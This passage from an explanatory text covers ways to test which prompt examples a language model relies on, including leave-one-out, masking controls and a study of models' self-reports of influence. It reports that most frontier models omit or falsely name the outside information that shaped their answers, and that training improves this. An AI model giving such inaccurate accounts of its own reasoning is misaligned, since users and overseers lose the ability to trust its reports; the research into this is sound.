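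A model can also ignore a wrong label. This may be why leave-one-out, a direct measure of effect, did little better than chance at finding the wrong labels in *DETAIL*. Each prompt had only one query, and a single wrong label may hardly affect the answer when 16 others are correct. In a separate experiment with one wrong label, accuracy was higher when that label was near the beginning or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle.

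Leave-one-out doesn't always fail this test, since it found wrong labels much better in the tables of Benihaddadene and colleagues. Their results also show that finding wrong labels and matching deletion effects are different abilities. On TabICLv2, TICDA and DemoShapley matched leave-one-out about equally well, but TICDA scored 0.89 at finding wrong labels and DemoShapley scored 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. A good score for finding wrong labels supports using a method to clean data, but it is weak evidence that the method shows which examples a model relies on.

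### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call their two conditions for faithful scores agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If Δ is the observed change in the output's logit, Δ̂ the change that the scores predict and *ξ* the tolerance, agreement requires

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

This test is stricter than a rank correlation because the predicted effects must have the right size. The same rule applies to the illustration, which measures probabilities instead of logits. With a tolerance of 0.05, the scaled weights pass for six of the eight examples. They fail for examples 3 and 7, the ones in the analyst's claim, where they predict effects of 0.11 and 0.09 but the measured effects are 0.20 and 0.01. Equal weights pass for five examples, so the number of passes alone is weak evidence for the scaled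 weights.

An intervention is a valid test only if the model learned to handle that kind of intervention in training. Common ways to make part of a prompt "absent", such as replacing it with zero vectors or random tokens, may not meet this condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that analysts can't reliably fix this after training, so they train their own model, Steerling-8B, to restore text in which a special mask token has replaced some of the words. The model therefore learns to treat a mask as a position with no information.

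Training with masks may not make every masked prompt familiar, though. In the basic procedure that Madsen and colleagues describe, each token is hidden independently with the same probability, so the model will almost never see a text in which one whole example is hidden and everything else is visible. It has to generalize from similar cases, which is probably easier for it than for a model that has never seen a mask.

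Most users have an ordinary language model and can't change its training. For them, deleting an example is probably safer than blocking attention or replacing internal vectors, as long as they delete the whole example, because a message left without its label may also confuse the model.

To detect some of the damage masking does, the tester can add a neutral sentence to the prompt, check that deleting it changes nothing, and then mask it instead. If masking the sentence lowers the probability of "velp" by 0.05, an effect of 0.06 from masking example 6 is little evidence that the model relies on that example. Failing this control is a good reason to use deletion instead, though passing it doesn't prove that masking is harmless everywhere.

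### Asking the model what it relied on

A user can also ask the model which examples it used. Its answer is a claim about reliance and has to pass the same tests, even though it may sound more convincing than a list of numbers.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested a model's statements about what it had relied on to answer questions. Each question came with a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, that pointed to a particular answer. The model answered the question and made its statement in a final line. The researchers then removed the outside information and ran the model four more times.

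The information counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and in at most one of the four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer with it, or gave that answer in at least three of the runs without it. The remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two of the runs without the information, were left out.

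Four runs make a fairly coarse test. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without help, chance alone decides the label. The information is labeled influential in 31% of such cases and non-influential in another 31%, and the rest are dropped. Still, when annotators reviewed 100 cases in which a trained model's statement was wrong, they questioned only 8 of the influence labels.

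A model makes an omission when it fails to name influential information, and a false attribution when it names information that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues combine these errors into balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always names the information scores 0.5, as does one that never names it.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them named only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference, so its statements were barely informative. GPT-5.5 did better, naming 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of those that made no difference.

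Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own answers, changing only the final line so that it matched the result of the removal test. They call this method CREDIT. These are the results for user suggestions:

| Model | Omissions before and after | False attributions before and after | Balanced accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
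| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Qwen3-8B still scored 0.50 after training with shuffled labels, so the improvement came from the removal results rather than from practice at writing the line. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that changed its answer. After training to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the model scored 0.74 on the reasoning but still 0.50 on the final answer that users see.

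A simple rule also does well here: naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. In the harder cases, where the answer does match, this rule can only score 0.5. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these cases from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82, so the trained models had learned more than to check for a match.

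The training carried over only partly to other kinds of information. Qwen3-8B's score for reporting its reliance on a search tool's output fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after it was trained on suggestions alone. It had mostly learned to name "your suggested answer" or nothing. Models trained on four kinds of information scored between 0.75 and 0.79 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. The two Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where that answer was the influential piece.

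Choosing among eight worked examples is probably even harder. Each piece of information in the study pointed directly to an answer, whereas an example such as "You charged my card twice: velp" only helps to show a rule. A model trained on leave-one-out results would also learn to say that it relied on neither of two interchangeable examples, because removing either one alone changes little. When the stakes are high, Zhou and colleagues advise using a model's statements about what it relied on alongside reruns without the information, not in place of them.
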